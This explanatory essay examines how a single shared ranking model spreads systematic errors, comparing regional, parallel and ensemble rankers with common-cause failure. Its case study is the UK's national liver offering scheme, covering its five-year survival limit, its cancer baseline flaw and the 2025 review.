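# Shared errors in a single national ranking model, and what parallel rankers change

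## How one flaw in a shared ranking reaches everyone in the queue

A ranking model, or ranker, is a formula or trained model that gives each case a score and sorts the cases by it. Public bodies and firms use rankers to allocate things that are in short supply, such as donor organs, doctors' time and job interviews. The score is usually a prediction, such as the risk of dying within a year. The order is the list of cases from highest score to lowest, and the cut-off is the place in that list below which a case gets nothing or has to wait. Some rankers are machine-learning systems and others are ordinary statistical formulas, but the difference doesn't matter for most of the arithmetic below.

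Researchers speak of a monoculture when all decisions of one kind rest on the same ranker, or on closely similar ones. The word comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a crop if every field holds the same plant. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applied it to many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened it to different systems that share components, such as training data. The wider sense is more useful because two rankers from rival suppliers can have the same flaw if both learned from the same records. The United Kingdom's liver offering scheme is a monoculture even in the narrow sense, because one statistical formula (not an AI system) orders patients across the country.

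Every ranker makes errors, some random and some systematic. Random errors vary from case to case without a pattern, as when a laboratory reads one blood sample a little high or a clerk types a wrong digit. A patient who was unlucky this month will probably not be unlucky next month, and if several rankers score the same patient independently, their random errors tend to cancel when the scores are averaged. A systematic bias pushes the scores of a whole kind of case in the same direction every time the model runs. For example, a formula that ignores a symptom common in one disease will underrate people with that disease until somebody changes it.

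### Six patients and three places

Suppose six patients, A to F, have true needs of 90, 85, 80, 75, 70 and 65 on a scale that everyone accepts. There are three places, so A, B and C should get them.

A ranker that subtracts 12 from everyone's score does no harm here. The scores fall to 78, 73, 68 and so on, and the order stays the same. It would do harm if the rule were "treat everyone above 80", but in a queue for a fixed number of places, only the differences between scores count. Now suppose the ranker subtracts 12 only from A and C, because they have a condition that it handles badly.

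| Patient | True need | Model's score | Rank by need | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 78 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 80 | 68 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 75 | 75 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 5 | 4 |
| F | 65 | 65 | 6 | 6 |

C loses the third place to D. The ranker scored B, D and E correctly, but all three still changed position. If the ranker had instead scored C correctly and added 12 to D's score, D would have jumped to second and C would again have dropped below the cut-off, but an auditor who looked only at C's file would find nothing wrong with it.

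A had the same amount subtracted as C and still got a place. With two places, or with five, the flaw would have changed nobody's outcome. The flaw harms people near the cut-off, so the damage is easy to miss in any overall figure. The three patients who get places have a combined need of 250 instead of the best possible 255, a loss of two per cent, but C gets no place.

The bias also holds C back repeatedly, because donor organs arrive one at a time and patients join the list in between. If a new patient with a true need of 70 and without the condition joins after each organ, C, with a score of 68, stays behind every newcomer, although C's true need is ten points higher than theirs. If a one-off laboratory mistake had lowered C's score by 12 points, the next blood test would probably have corrected it. The model's bias lowers the score again at each run, and because there is only one list,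 C doesn't rank third anywhere.

### Three ways to use five rankers

A health service worried about this could commission five rankers instead of one and use them in at least three ways. Each region could have its own ranker for its own patients and places. Or each ranker could order every patient in the country, with each hospital filling its places from its own ranker's list. Or all five could order everyone, and a fixed rule could merge the five orders into one, which makes the five an ensemble. In the last two cases the rankers are parallel, meaning that they score the same people without using each other's results. Studies of hiring mostly concern the second arrangement and studies of machine learning the third, so "more diversity" can mean different things in the two literatures.

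To compare them, suppose each model has a 0.1 probability of having the flaw that takes 12 points from A and C, independently of the others.

A single model used nationwide has a 10% chance of marking down every patient with the condition and a 90% chance of marking down none of them.

Using five regional models, in regions of equal size, does not change the expected harm. On average, 10% of the patients with the condition still live under a flawed model. But the harm clusters differently. The chance that all five models are flawed is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. The chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and in most of those cases exactly one is. The service therefore swaps a one-in-ten chance of failing the whole group for a much higher chance of failing part of it. The average number of people harmed gives no reason to prefer either arrangement, so the case for regional models needs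 some other advantage. For instance, a region where patients with the condition die on the list unusually often will stand out against the other four. One disadvantage is that two patients with identical needs can now get different answers because of where they live. And since no patient appears on two lists, nobody can compare two scores for the same person.

The hospital arrangement is less obvious, but the six patients can illustrate it. Suppose that in each round three of the five hospitals, drawn by lot, have one place each and choose in turn. The first hospital takes A if its ranker is sound and B if it is flawed. The second takes the other, even if its ranker is flawed, because the marked-down A, at 78, still beats D. The third takes C if its ranker is sound and D if it is flawed. C's chance of losing out in that round therefore depends only on the third hospital's ranker and is 10%,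 the same as under one national model.

This is a small instance of a point that Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. A candidate can miss out under a "polyculture" of many different algorithms without coming last on any list. Someone ranked second on every list gets nothing if each list has a different person at the top. This is their reply to the usual case for polyculture, which is that a single ranker can shut a group out by itself, while under polyculture every ranker would have to be biased against the group at once. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without under either system. For three candidates, two firms and purely random rankings, they calculate that a given candidate is left over a third of the time either way, in 2 of 6 possible rankings when the firms share one and in 12 of 36 pairs of rankings when they don't.

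I think the argument succeeds for a single round, but it is weaker over many. If the one national model is flawed, C loses to D each time the same contest comes up. If one of the five hospitals' rankers is flawed, C loses only when that hospital happens to choose third, about one round in five. C is certain to lose every round only if all five rankers are flawed, which has a probability of 0.001%. Hedden and Raghavan also consider repeated rounds and answer that a fixed set of rankers may leave the same people out year after year, which is correct when the hospitals always choose in the same order. They also accept that if every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, using a single algorithm is certain to exclude a group, while using several is not.

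One argument for a single ranker deserves weight: investigators can trace a bad outcome to its source much more easily when outcomes follow directly from one order than when they depend on five orders and on who chose first. Parallel rankers also have costs for applicants. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets*, a theoretical paper from 2025, finds that more correlation between rankings makes the overall outcome more efficient for them, though it can widen inequality if the rankings correlate more for one group than for another.

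The merged order does best on these assumptions. If it places C above D whenever at least three of the five rankers do, the flaw reaches the final order only when three or more models have it. The chance of that is 0.86%, compared with 10% for one model. No region or hospital is worse off than another.

The effect of a flaw also depends on how the service merges the five scores. If it averages them instead of counting votes, one flawed model lowers C's score from 80 to 77.6, two lower it to 75.2, and three lower it to 72.8. D stands at 75, so C keeps the place until three models are flawed, as with the vote. The two rules agree here only because of where D happens to stand. If D's true need had been 78, one flawed model would have been enough for C to lose the place, and the chance of that would have been 41%. Each flawed model shifts the average a little, whereas a majority vote is unaffected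 until most of the models are flawed, and then the flaw has its full effect.

Hedden and Raghavan simulated a similar comparison for hiring, with 1,000 candidates whose true quality had a standard deviation of 1 and rankers whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.5. The firms hired the best people when they all used an average of every ranker's scores. Separate rankings did almost as well, and a single ordinary ranking shared by all the firms did somewhat worse. The errors were random noise drawn independently for each firm, so the simulation provides evidence about random error but little about bias. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt whether merging is practical, since each ranker may need its own inputs (a personality test for one, social media data for another), and collecting all of them for every candidate costs money.

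### When the five share a cause

All of these figures rest on the assumption that the flaw affects each model separately, which is often false. Several rankers can fail together because of a common cause, meaning something they share, such as an input, a data source or a training target.

Suppose that a common cause puts the flaw into all five models with probability 0.03, and that otherwise each model acquires it separately with probability 0.07. Each model's chance of being flawed is then 9.8%, almost the same as before. Testing the models one at a time will therefore show no difference, even though the joint probabilities are very different.

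| | Independent flaws | With a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One national model is flawed | 10% | 9.8% |
| All five regional models are flawed | 0.001% | 3.0% |
| At least one regional model is flawed | 41% | 33% |
| A majority of five is flawed | 0.86% | 3.3% |

The majority of five is still better than one model, but by a factor of three instead of nearly twelve. The common cause accounts for 3 points of the remaining 3.3% error rate, and adding more models built in the same way would not remove them. Even with fifty models, the error rate would still be 3%. The chance that all five regions fail together has risen about three thousandfold.

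Bommasani and colleagues propose measuring this by dividing the observed rate at which people fail with every decision-maker by the rate expected if failures were independent, which is the product of the individual failure rates. A ratio of 1 means that people fail with every ranker no more often than they would by chance. The ratio is 1 for the five models with separate flaws and about 3,300 with the common cause. The second figure is so large partly because the expected rate is tiny, so it is best read alongside the observed rate of 3%.

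There is little reason to expect rankers to err independently in practice. Hedden and Raghavan list some causes of error that human judges share, such as hiring managers' tendency to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. They expect algorithms to make correlated errors too, because developers train them on overlapping datasets and feed them the same résumés. Rankers can also share a target variable, the measurable quantity a model learns to predict, which may differ from what its users care about. If five suppliers all predict hospital costs because nobody recorded need, all five will underrate patients who need a lot of care but have low costs. The correlation between real models has to be measured, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that any claim of excess agreement depends on the baseline chosen for independence.

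### What averaging can and can't remove

For scores, as opposed to votes, there is an exact formula. Let each of k rankers give a patient a score equal to the true need, plus a bias b, plus a random error with mean zero and variance s². (The variance is the average squared size of the error; its square root, s, is the standard deviation.) Let the random errors of any two rankers have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together in step. The variance of the sum of the k errors is then k·s² for the errors themselves plus k(k − 1)·r·s² for all the pairs. Dividing by k², because an average divides the sum by k, gives

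variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/k).

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same. If s = 10 points, the average of five rankers with unrelated errors is typically off by 4.5 points. With r = 0.5 it is off by 7.7 points, and using a thousand such rankers would only reduce that to 7.1. At that correlation, the average of any number of rankers is no more accurate than the average of two independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting errors, notes in its account of monoculture that if several institutions use the same model, their errors are perfectly correlated. In that case r is 1, and averaging does not reduce the error.

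The formula is standard in statistics. The chapter *Random Forests* in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, uses it to explain a method that averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. The method works largely by reducing r, the correlation between trees, often to 0.05 or lower. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the data, and each split in a tree is chosen from a small random subset of the inputs. In the chapter's test on spam e-mail, the random forest misclassified 4.88% of messages, compared with 5.4% for averaged trees without the restriction on inputs.

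The formula does not include the bias b. If all five rankers subtract 12 from C, each score is 68, and so is their average. Likewise, in the textbook, the average of the trees has the same bias as any single tree, so "the only hope of improvement is through variance reduction".

Whether a flaw counts as bias or random error depends partly on how many rankers we consider. For the patients of one hospital, a model that always subtracts 12 points has a systematic bias. Across five models that could each acquire the flaw independently, the same 12 points behave like random error. A patient's expected loss is 1.2 points with either one model or the average of five, but averaging reduces the standard deviation of the loss from 3.6 to 1.6. Separate rankers help against bias to the extent that it varies from one ranker to the next, so they don't help against a flaw that every supplier is bound to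 have.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) put this in general form in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*. For many ways of measuring error, the expected error of an ensemble equals the average bias of its members, plus their average variance, minus a diversity term that measures how much they disagree. For squared error and a plain average, a simpler identity, due to Krogh and Vedelsby, holds for each single case: the ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the mean squared deviation of their scores from the ensemble average. Suppose two of five rankers are flawed and give patient C a score of 68, while the other three give the correct score of 80. The ensemble average is 75.2, the average squared error is 57.6, and the mean squared deviation is 34.56. The difference is 23.04, which is the squared error of the ensemble, 4.8 squared. If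 all five rankers are flawed in the same way, their scores don't deviate from the average, and the ensemble's squared error is the full 144.

A service can compute the scatter without knowing C's true need. If it runs five rankers on the same patients, it can send those whose scores diverge to a clinician. This would catch C when two models are flawed, but not when all five are, because five scores of 68 look like firm agreement.

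However, the identity may not carry over to decisions. The guarantee that an average is at least as good as its members are on average holds for squared error, but a decision about whether C gets a place is either right or wrong. For such outcomes, Wood and colleagues find that the effect of diversity depends on how the true answers are distributed. Voting can make things worse. If each of five models independently had a 60% chance of carrying the flaw, a majority would carry it 68% of the time.

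### Common-cause failure in engineering

Engineers met this problem long before anyone used rankers. Aircraft makers fit some controls in triplicate so that two working units can outvote a faulty one. They calculate the tiny failure probability for the whole by multiplying the small probabilities for the parts, which is valid only if the parts fail independently. Three valves from one bad batch, or three pumps that the same technician reassembled wrongly, do not fail independently, and engineers call the result a common-cause failure. A *Technical Note* in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, on the definition of the term, reports that such failures have occurred in virtually all complex technological systems that use redundancy. It also reports that the term has no standard definition and that people use it to mean different things.

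Nuclear regulators apply this idea as a working rule, and it transfers well to rankers. When inspectors find a defective component, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also raises its estimate of the probability that the same deficiency has affected all the redundant components beside it. According to NUREG-2225, the NRC's 2018 report on the method, this increased potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the risk. The adjustment can be large. If someone discovers the flaw in one of the five models, the chance that the other four all have it too is 0.01% if flaws arise independently, but 31% with the common cause.

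## The United Kingdom's liver offering scheme

Until 2018, most livers donated in the United Kingdom went first to the transplant centre in whose zone the donor had died, and doctors there chose a patient largely by how ill each one was. On 20 March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, replaced the zones with one national ranking for most adults who need a liver. The formula that produces the ranking is a survival regression, a statistical method medical researchers have used for decades. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues still call it AI in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, because it comes from a data-driven optimisation and nobody can work it out in their head. A reader objected in the comments that calling it AI was itself snake oil.

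The national order applies to livers from donors whose death doctors have confirmed by brain-stem tests. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), super-urgent patients come first, followed by some small groups, such as children with a rare liver tumour and people who also need a heart, lung or bowel. For each remaining liver, a computer randomly picks one of two lists. Nine times in ten it picks the list of people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, and one time in ten the list of people with "variant syndromes", such as an itch so severe that they cannot sleep. Patients on the variant list are ranked by waiting time. On the chronic disease and cancer list, patients whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's are ranked by a score.

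Each offer is for a named patient. The patient's centre has 45 minutes to accept or refuse, but it can't give the liver to another patient on its list.

### Two survival curves and a subtraction

The scheme makes two predictions for every eligible patient each time a liver becomes available. One model predicts how long the patient would live without a transplant, which measures need. A second predicts how long the patient would live with this particular liver. The Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) is the second prediction minus the first, and the patient with the largest difference gets the first offer. The original calculation used 28 facts about the donor and recipient. The current policy lists 22, of which 16 describe the recipient (including age, bilirubin and sodium) and 6 describe the donor.

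Each model starts from a baseline curve, which gives the share of reference patients still alive after a month, a year and so on. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a paper by its statisticians, describes the original reference patient for people without cancer: a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease who joined the list in 2006. For everybody else the model raises or lowers the risk of death according to how their age, blood tests and other factors differ from his. In the standard version of the method, Cox regression,

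share alive at time t = (baseline share alive at time t)^R,

where R is the patient's risk relative to the reference patient. If 80% of reference patients survive a year and a patient runs twice their risk, the predicted chance of surviving the year is 0.8², or 64%. The area under the resulting curve is the patient's expected survival time. An error in the baseline therefore enters the prediction for every patient who shares it, which makes it a systematic bias.

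### The five-year limit

Both areas stop at five years because the developers lacked follow-up data for longer periods. As Narayanan and colleagues point out, about 85% of recipients survive five years after a transplant, so the expected survival with a new liver is roughly 4.5 years for most kinds of patient. The second model therefore hardly affects the order, and the score, which is meant to measure benefit, is roughly 4.5 years minus the time the patient would survive without a transplant.

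Two invented patients illustrate the effect on age. The older patient would live an average of one year without a transplant and 14 years with one. The younger patient would live an average of two and a half years without a transplant and 35 years with one. For simplicity, suppose that each faces a constant yearly risk of death. Expected survival within a window of T years is then m(1 − e^(−T/m)), where m is the average survival with no limit.

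| Years of life counted | Older patient | Younger patient |
|---|---|---|
| Without a transplant, over five years | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| With a transplant, over five years | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Gain over five years | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Gain over ten years | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 13.0 | 32.5 |

Over five years, the older patient ranks first. Over ten years the two are nearly level, and over a lifetime the younger patient gains more than twice as much. The five-year limit excludes almost all of the younger patient's advantage, which comes in later decades, but younger patients are still at a disadvantage because they tend to survive longer without a transplant.

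In 2015, three years before the scheme started, a patient group told its designers that capping survival at five years would undercount the benefit to younger patients. The group added that young adults would be affected most, because children and small adults had priority for some livers while young adults had to compete with everybody else. Narayanan and colleagues, who quote the objection at length, think that people reviewing an algorithm pay too much attention to its inputs and too little to its target variable. That seems right here, since nothing in the list of inputs looks odd.

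The main study of the age effect is a modelling study by Attia and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* in 2024. They compared the score with the UKELD, an older measure of liver disease severity based on a few blood tests. They concluded that the predicted benefit for older patients, including some too well to qualify for the waiting list, exceeded that for many younger patients with a UKELD above 60, which counts as highly urgent. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient charities, quotes this conclusion. A five-year limit can't produce that result by itself, because it would give roughly equal scores to two patients who had the same prospects without a transplant. Age must also substantially lower older patients' predicted survival on the list, and the limit then stops the second model from offsetting that effect.

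Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, went further, telling the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no patient under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. Transplants in the scheme's first year don't show such a complete bar. The 2021 paper by NHS Blood and Transplant covers 1,194 registered patients and the livers they received from 559 donors between April 2018 and March 2019. Of the patients aged 17 to 29, 51% received a liver. The share was 38% for those aged 30 to 49, the lowest of these age groups, 45% for those in their fifties and 55% for those in their sixties.

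However, actual transplants reflect the score only imperfectly, because centres refuse some offers and the liver then goes elsewhere. When the statisticians simulated the version of the score they were about to recommend, giving each liver to the top-ranked patient, the share fell to 39% for those aged 17 to 29 and 34% for those aged 30 to 49, and rose to 63% for those in their sixties. This is a clear age gradient, but it falls some way short of Trivedi's claim.

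### How cancer came to lengthen life

The second flaw is harder to see because neither of the scheme's formulas has it on its own. The developers built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using separate data, and each model had its own baseline curve. The reference patient for the cancer model was a 57-year-old man with a single 2.6 cm tumour. His liver worked much better than that of the reference patient without cancer. His level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, was 22, compared with 62.

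The coefficients within either model can look sensible, with higher bilirubin and bigger tumours both meaning higher risk. But neither model has a coefficient for having cancer, so the effect of cancer appears only when someone runs one patient's figures through both models and compares the answers. Other things being equal, the models predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than a patient without it. Attia and colleagues published this finding in *The Lancet* in March 2023, under a title that called the algorithm's output implausible.

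The scheme scores patients by subtracting their predicted survival without a transplant from their predicted survival with one. Suppose the cancer and non-cancer models both predict that a hypothetical patient would live 4.5 years with a transplant, but without one the non-cancer model predicts 1.8 years and the cancer model predicts 3.0. The patient would score 2.7 years if recorded without cancer and 1.5 years if recorded with it, so adding a tumour to the record would move the patient down the list. Attia and colleagues found that cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in the scheme's first three years.

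The statisticians attribute the problem with the baselines to having very few deaths to work from. Almost everyone on the list dies, leaves it or receives a transplant within two years, so there is little data on survival without a transplant in years three to five. The curves for those years depended heavily on which year's patients served as the reference group, and the trends were inconsistent within each of the two patient groups and between them.

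The statisticians then ran 14 simulations on the same donors and patients, changing the data and the baselines. Liver cancer patients made up 21% of the simulated waiting list.

| Version of the score | Livers with a cancer patient first | Deaths or removals through deterioration | Estimated patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing score | 26 (5%) | 49 | 4,086 |
| Newer data, earliest year as baseline | 15 (3%) | 51 | 4,131 |
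| Newer data, latest year as baseline | 116 (21%) | 45 | 3,740 |
| Newer data, latest group of years as baseline | 126 (23%) | 42 | 3,725 |
| Version recommended in 2021 | 82 (15%) | 48 | 3,886 |

The second and third rows use the same data and differ only in the baseline year. Changing that year raised cancer patients' share of first places from 3% to 21%, though no patient and few doctors would have heard of the choice. Across all 14 simulations, the number of deaths and removals stayed between 42 and 52, so anyone who judged the score by total deaths would have had trouble telling these versions apart.

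The working group settled the matter with a judgement about fairness. It rejected versions that put cancer patients first for less than 10% of donors, which it considered too far below their share of the list, and versions that went above their share. Instead of relying on the registry, the recommended version takes its baselines from published studies, including one of cancer patients who might have been suitable for a transplant but didn't get one. By the statisticians' own estimate, this change lost about 200 patient-years, or 5%, compared with the existing score. That estimate also depends on uncertain survival curves, so the loss may not be real, but the group was evidently willing to accept it.

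The group was less concerned about age. Patients aged 60 or over made up 33% of the list and received 38% of the livers in the 2018/19 count, but 45% in the recommended simulation. The paper attributes this to the higher priority for cancer patients, who are older. Adjusting the score to give cancer patients a fairer share therefore probably made the age disparity worse, but the group did not correct it.

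The criticism drew two replies in *The Lancet*. According to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and colleagues wrote that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also pointed to lower mortality on the waiting list. Qu and Schmelzle wrote that MELD, the severity score the critics preferred, has its own problems with cancer patients. Attia's group answered in July 2023.

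Raj and colleagues give the danger of the cancer returning as a reason for making some cancer patients wait. That danger affects survival after a transplant, so it belongs in the second model and can't explain why the first model should predict that a tumour prolongs life. If doctors think early transplants are unwise for certain cancers, they can write a rule to that effect and defend it. Qu and Schmelzle's point is fair, and it weakens the hope that a simpler formula would avoid such flaws.

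### Fewer deaths on the list

Narayanan and colleagues accept that, despite these problems, the scheme saves more lives than the system it replaced. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), by Allen and colleagues in the *Journal of Hepatology*, evaluated the scheme's first two years and found lower mortality on the waiting list.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, gives the longer series of results. Of the 2,808 adults who joined the elective list in the three years to March 2017, 307 (10.9%) died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Among those who joined in the scheme's first two years, 140 of 1,964 (7.1%) did. The rate then rose to 12% among those who joined in 2020/21, during the pandemic, and has since been 8% or 9%. The share of patients who received a transplant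 within a year was between 65% and 71% before the scheme, rose to 74% in its first year, and has been around 60% since 2020.

It is difficult to say how much of the early improvement is due to the score, because two things changed on the same day. The United Kingdom began to rank patients by predicted benefit, and it also pooled most livers donated after brain death nationally, so that a very ill patient in one region could receive a liver from another. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the pooling and a better measure of need caused the improvement, because the post-transplant model contributes so little. The simulations are compatible with that. There were 49 simulated deaths or removals under the existing score, against 61 in reality, but the totals for every other version of the score were also well below 61, including those that ranked cancer patients very differently. A national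 ranking by almost any reasonable measure of need might have saved as many people.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The death rate across the whole list can fall even if the scheme is systematically biased against one group on it. As in the six-patient example, when one person loses a place, someone else gains it, so the total barely changes.

### How long the faults lasted

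The scheme has had other faults besides these two, and they took very different amounts of time to repair.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | A patient group objects to the five-year limit |
| 20 March 2018 | The scheme starts |
| 11 September 2019 | An untested change alters how many patients appear in the national order |
| 19 September 2019 | Staff remove the change |
| November 2019 | The Liver Advisory Group agrees to review cancer patients' access |
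| November 2021 | Statisticians recommend new baselines |
| 4 October 2022 | The new baselines and estimates take effect |
| 23 May 2023 | Inpatient status stops counting in the non-cancer models |
| April 2025 | Seven charities ask for a score that looks beyond five years |

The fault of September 2019 lasted eight days. An update meant for the kidney and pancreas schemes caused it by disrupting the liver list as well. Engineers worry about this kind of common cause when systems share equipment. NHS Blood and Transplant doesn't record who noticed the fault, but the number of names on the list changed each time the computer ran, which is easy to check.

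The flaw in the cancer model lasted four and a half years. It too first showed up in a count, when the committee that monitors the scheme became concerned about how few named offers liver cancer patients were getting. NHS Blood and Transplant records the agreement to look into it in November 2019, twenty months after the scheme began. The new baselines took effect almost three years later. The monitoring therefore worked moderately well, but the repair was slow, partly because the statisticians found that the obvious remedy, updating the data, gave unstable results, and partly, no doubt, because of the pandemic.

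In the 2022 re-estimation, inpatient status was a statistically significant predictor for patients without cancer. Less than eight months later, the responsible committees set its effect to zero for all these patients at once. King's College Hospital received 919 offers of brain-death livers in 2021/22, 1,240 in the year from October 2022, and 774 in the year after that. The review does not link the jump to inpatient status, and the two may be unrelated. But the jump does show how unevenly a national ranking can distribute offers among centres after a few coefficients change.

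The five-year limit has outlasted all of these. Someone pointed it out before the scheme began, and in April 2025 the charities were still asking for a review of it, noting that longer follow-up data now exist. A missing name or an absence of cancer patients appears as an anomaly in the scheme's own figures, but the five-year limit doesn't, because each prediction can be accurate for the quantity it predicts. People monitoring the figures can't find this kind of error unless they already doubt the target variable.

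Patients had little chance to find it either. Narayanan and colleagues retell the story of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who learned by accident that the score existed. Her own liver doctors knew little about it. When she asked the NHS to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a web calculator that Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and one of Attia's co-authors, had built with his team. By trying different values, she saw how age affected the result. No doctor could override her score, and she could not appeal it.

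### Livers that the centres allocate

A patient with a low score may still get a liver another way, because most transplants don't follow the score. In its first seven and a half years, the scheme placed 2,389 livers with named patients on the chronic disease and cancer list, out of about 6,600 transplants from deceased donors. Super-urgent patients, children and the variant list account for part of the difference, and the transplant centres for most of it.

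Centres can choose the recipient for two groups of livers. The first is livers donated after brain death that enough centres have turned down. NHS Blood and Transplant offers these by fast track, and a centre that accepts one may choose who receives it. This happened with 777 livers. The second group is livers donated after circulatory death, which NHS Blood and Transplant never included in the national order. It offers each one to the centre in whose zone the donor died, then to a linked centre, and then by fast track. The centre that accepts it may give it to any suitable patient. These livers produced 1,699 transplants over the same period. The two groups total 2,476, slightly more than the number placed using the score.

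This second route resembles the arrangement in which each region ranks its own patients, except that the same people are on both lists. A patient whom the score places low nationally can still be the first choice of the doctors at one centre. Those doctors aren't strictly parallel rankers, because they can find out how their patients scored. That is an advantage here, because a doctor who knows that the score ranks a patient too low can deliberately make up for it, whereas an independent second ranker would do so only if it happened not to share the flaw.

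PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), says this happened. PSC scars the bile ducts, and the median age at diagnosis is in the twenties or thirties, so many patients reach the list fairly young. The charity's September 2025 statement, *NLOS*, calls the livers that centres allocate "a lifeline for some PSC patients", because doctors had some room to use them to offset the national score and shorten the wait.

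Some figures can be used to test this, and the best are for cancer. The ninety-month review gives quarterly outcomes for patients with liver cancer and for those with chronic liver disease. The following figures show the share of patients who received a transplant, by either route, within a year, averaged across quarters and weighted by the number of people who joined the list in each.

| Year of joining the list | Liver cancer | Chronic liver disease |
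|---|---|---|
| March 2014 to March 2017 | 74% | 68% |
| 2018/19 | 80% | 75% |
| 2019/20 | 69% | 73% |
| 2020/21 | 55% | 65% |
| 2021/22 | 64% | 60% |
| 2022/23 | 67% | 61% |
| 2023/24 | 68% | 62% |

In the first year of the scheme, when the score was at its worst for cancer patients, they were more likely to receive a transplant than before, and more likely than other patients. About 156 of the 195 who joined the list that year had a new liver within twelve months, but in roughly the same period cancer patients received only 66 of the 559 livers in the statisticians' count of brain-death donors. The two counts don't cover exactly the same people, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Most of the other transplants must have come through the centres' own choices, mainly using livers from circulatory-death donors.

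The protection didn't last. Among cancer patients who joined the list in 2020/21, 55% had a transplant within a year, and about 20% died or became too ill, up from about 8% before the scheme. For patients with chronic liver disease, the share who died or became too ill was about 10% that year. The pandemic had restricted both routes. From late March to early July 2020, centres were to use livers for clinically urgent patients. The following winter, four centres closed temporarily, centres suspended patients who could wait, and Birmingham took no circulatory-death livers between January and late April 2021. Patients with a small tumour and a working liver are seldom urgent by the usual tests. The second route may therefore have hidden most of the harm from the flawed model until the pandemic restricted that route, but the pandemic disrupted so much else that no single cause is certain.

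The evidence is thinner for age and for PSC. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that the mix of ages among recipients of circulatory-death livers changed over the periods it compares (p = 0.039), as did the mix of diseases (p = 0.0003). This is consistent with centres redirecting these livers, but the p-values don't show which patients gained. In the 2018/19 count of brain-death livers, 50% of the 111 PSC patients received one, slightly above the 47% average, and only one died or was too ill to stay on the list. These figures don't necessarily contradict PSC Support, whose complaint is mostly about long waits and the misery they cause, neither of which is counted in a score based on the risk of death. One patient in the charities' joint statement waited more than three years and described the time as existing rather than living.

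The second route also has drawbacks. According to the policy, a liver from a circulatory-death donor carries about twice the risk of graft failure. If centres used these livers to make up for a flaw in the score, the patients it had ranked too low tended to get the riskier organs, while the better ones went to patients it had ranked too high. The remedy also depended on where a patient was listed, on the supply of donors there and on whether the doctors knew the score needed correcting, which the specialists who treated Meredith apparently did not.

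### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant set up a formal review of the scheme, with patients, the public and clinicians taking part. Its committee presented draft recommendations at two webinars on 23 September 2025. Six days later, PSC Support issued a statement responding to a draft in some detail.

The draft proposed to replace the benefit score with one based on need. Besides the UKELD, the new score would include other clinical factors and measures of quality of life, although the committee conceded that nobody has yet validated a good measure for this purpose. The score would not use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients with variant syndromes or cancers would join the same system as everyone else, with standard "exception points" for diagnoses that the basic score underrates. Patients would immediately get an appeals process, and a public tool for calculating scores would replace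 the kind of investigation Meredith had to do.

Dropping the benefit model would change less than it seems, because the existing score already mostly measures need. The treatment of age matters more, since age affects the score through both the need model and the five-year limit. A need score that isn't adjusted for age would keep half of the problem. Exception points correct the ranking for a whole group, and they work if someone has noticed that the group is losing out. PSC Support therefore wants the designers to identify such groups before the new system starts. Appeals concern individual patients, and they might reveal a flaw that no committee had thought of if somebody records who appeals and why.

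The charity harshly criticises how slowly the scheme is being fixed. It cites the draft's finding that changes already agreed for the present scheme had not been implemented after more than five years, and it wants the redesign to be properly resourced, including with suitable computer systems. The new design is meant to be easier to adjust.

The committee had finished by the end of 2025. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation phase, but gave no date for the new score. Rowe co-authored both of Attia's papers, so one of the scheme's strongest critics now shares responsibility for its successor. Mumford heads the organ donation and transplantation studies team at NHS Blood and Transplant, whose statisticians maintain the existing score.

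They will also have to decide whether livers donated after circulatory death should join the national ranking. The case for including them gets stronger as their number grows, and most organ donors in the United Kingdom now die this way, according to Manas's bulletin. National ranking would end the differences between centres and give the sickest patients access to more livers, but it would also remove the only other ranking that most of these patients have. PSC Support argues that centres should keep choosing recipients until the new system is running and has been shown not to disadvantage any group. That order is sensible, because the last score also looked sound in its simulations.

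## Blood group and kidney function in United States transplant lists

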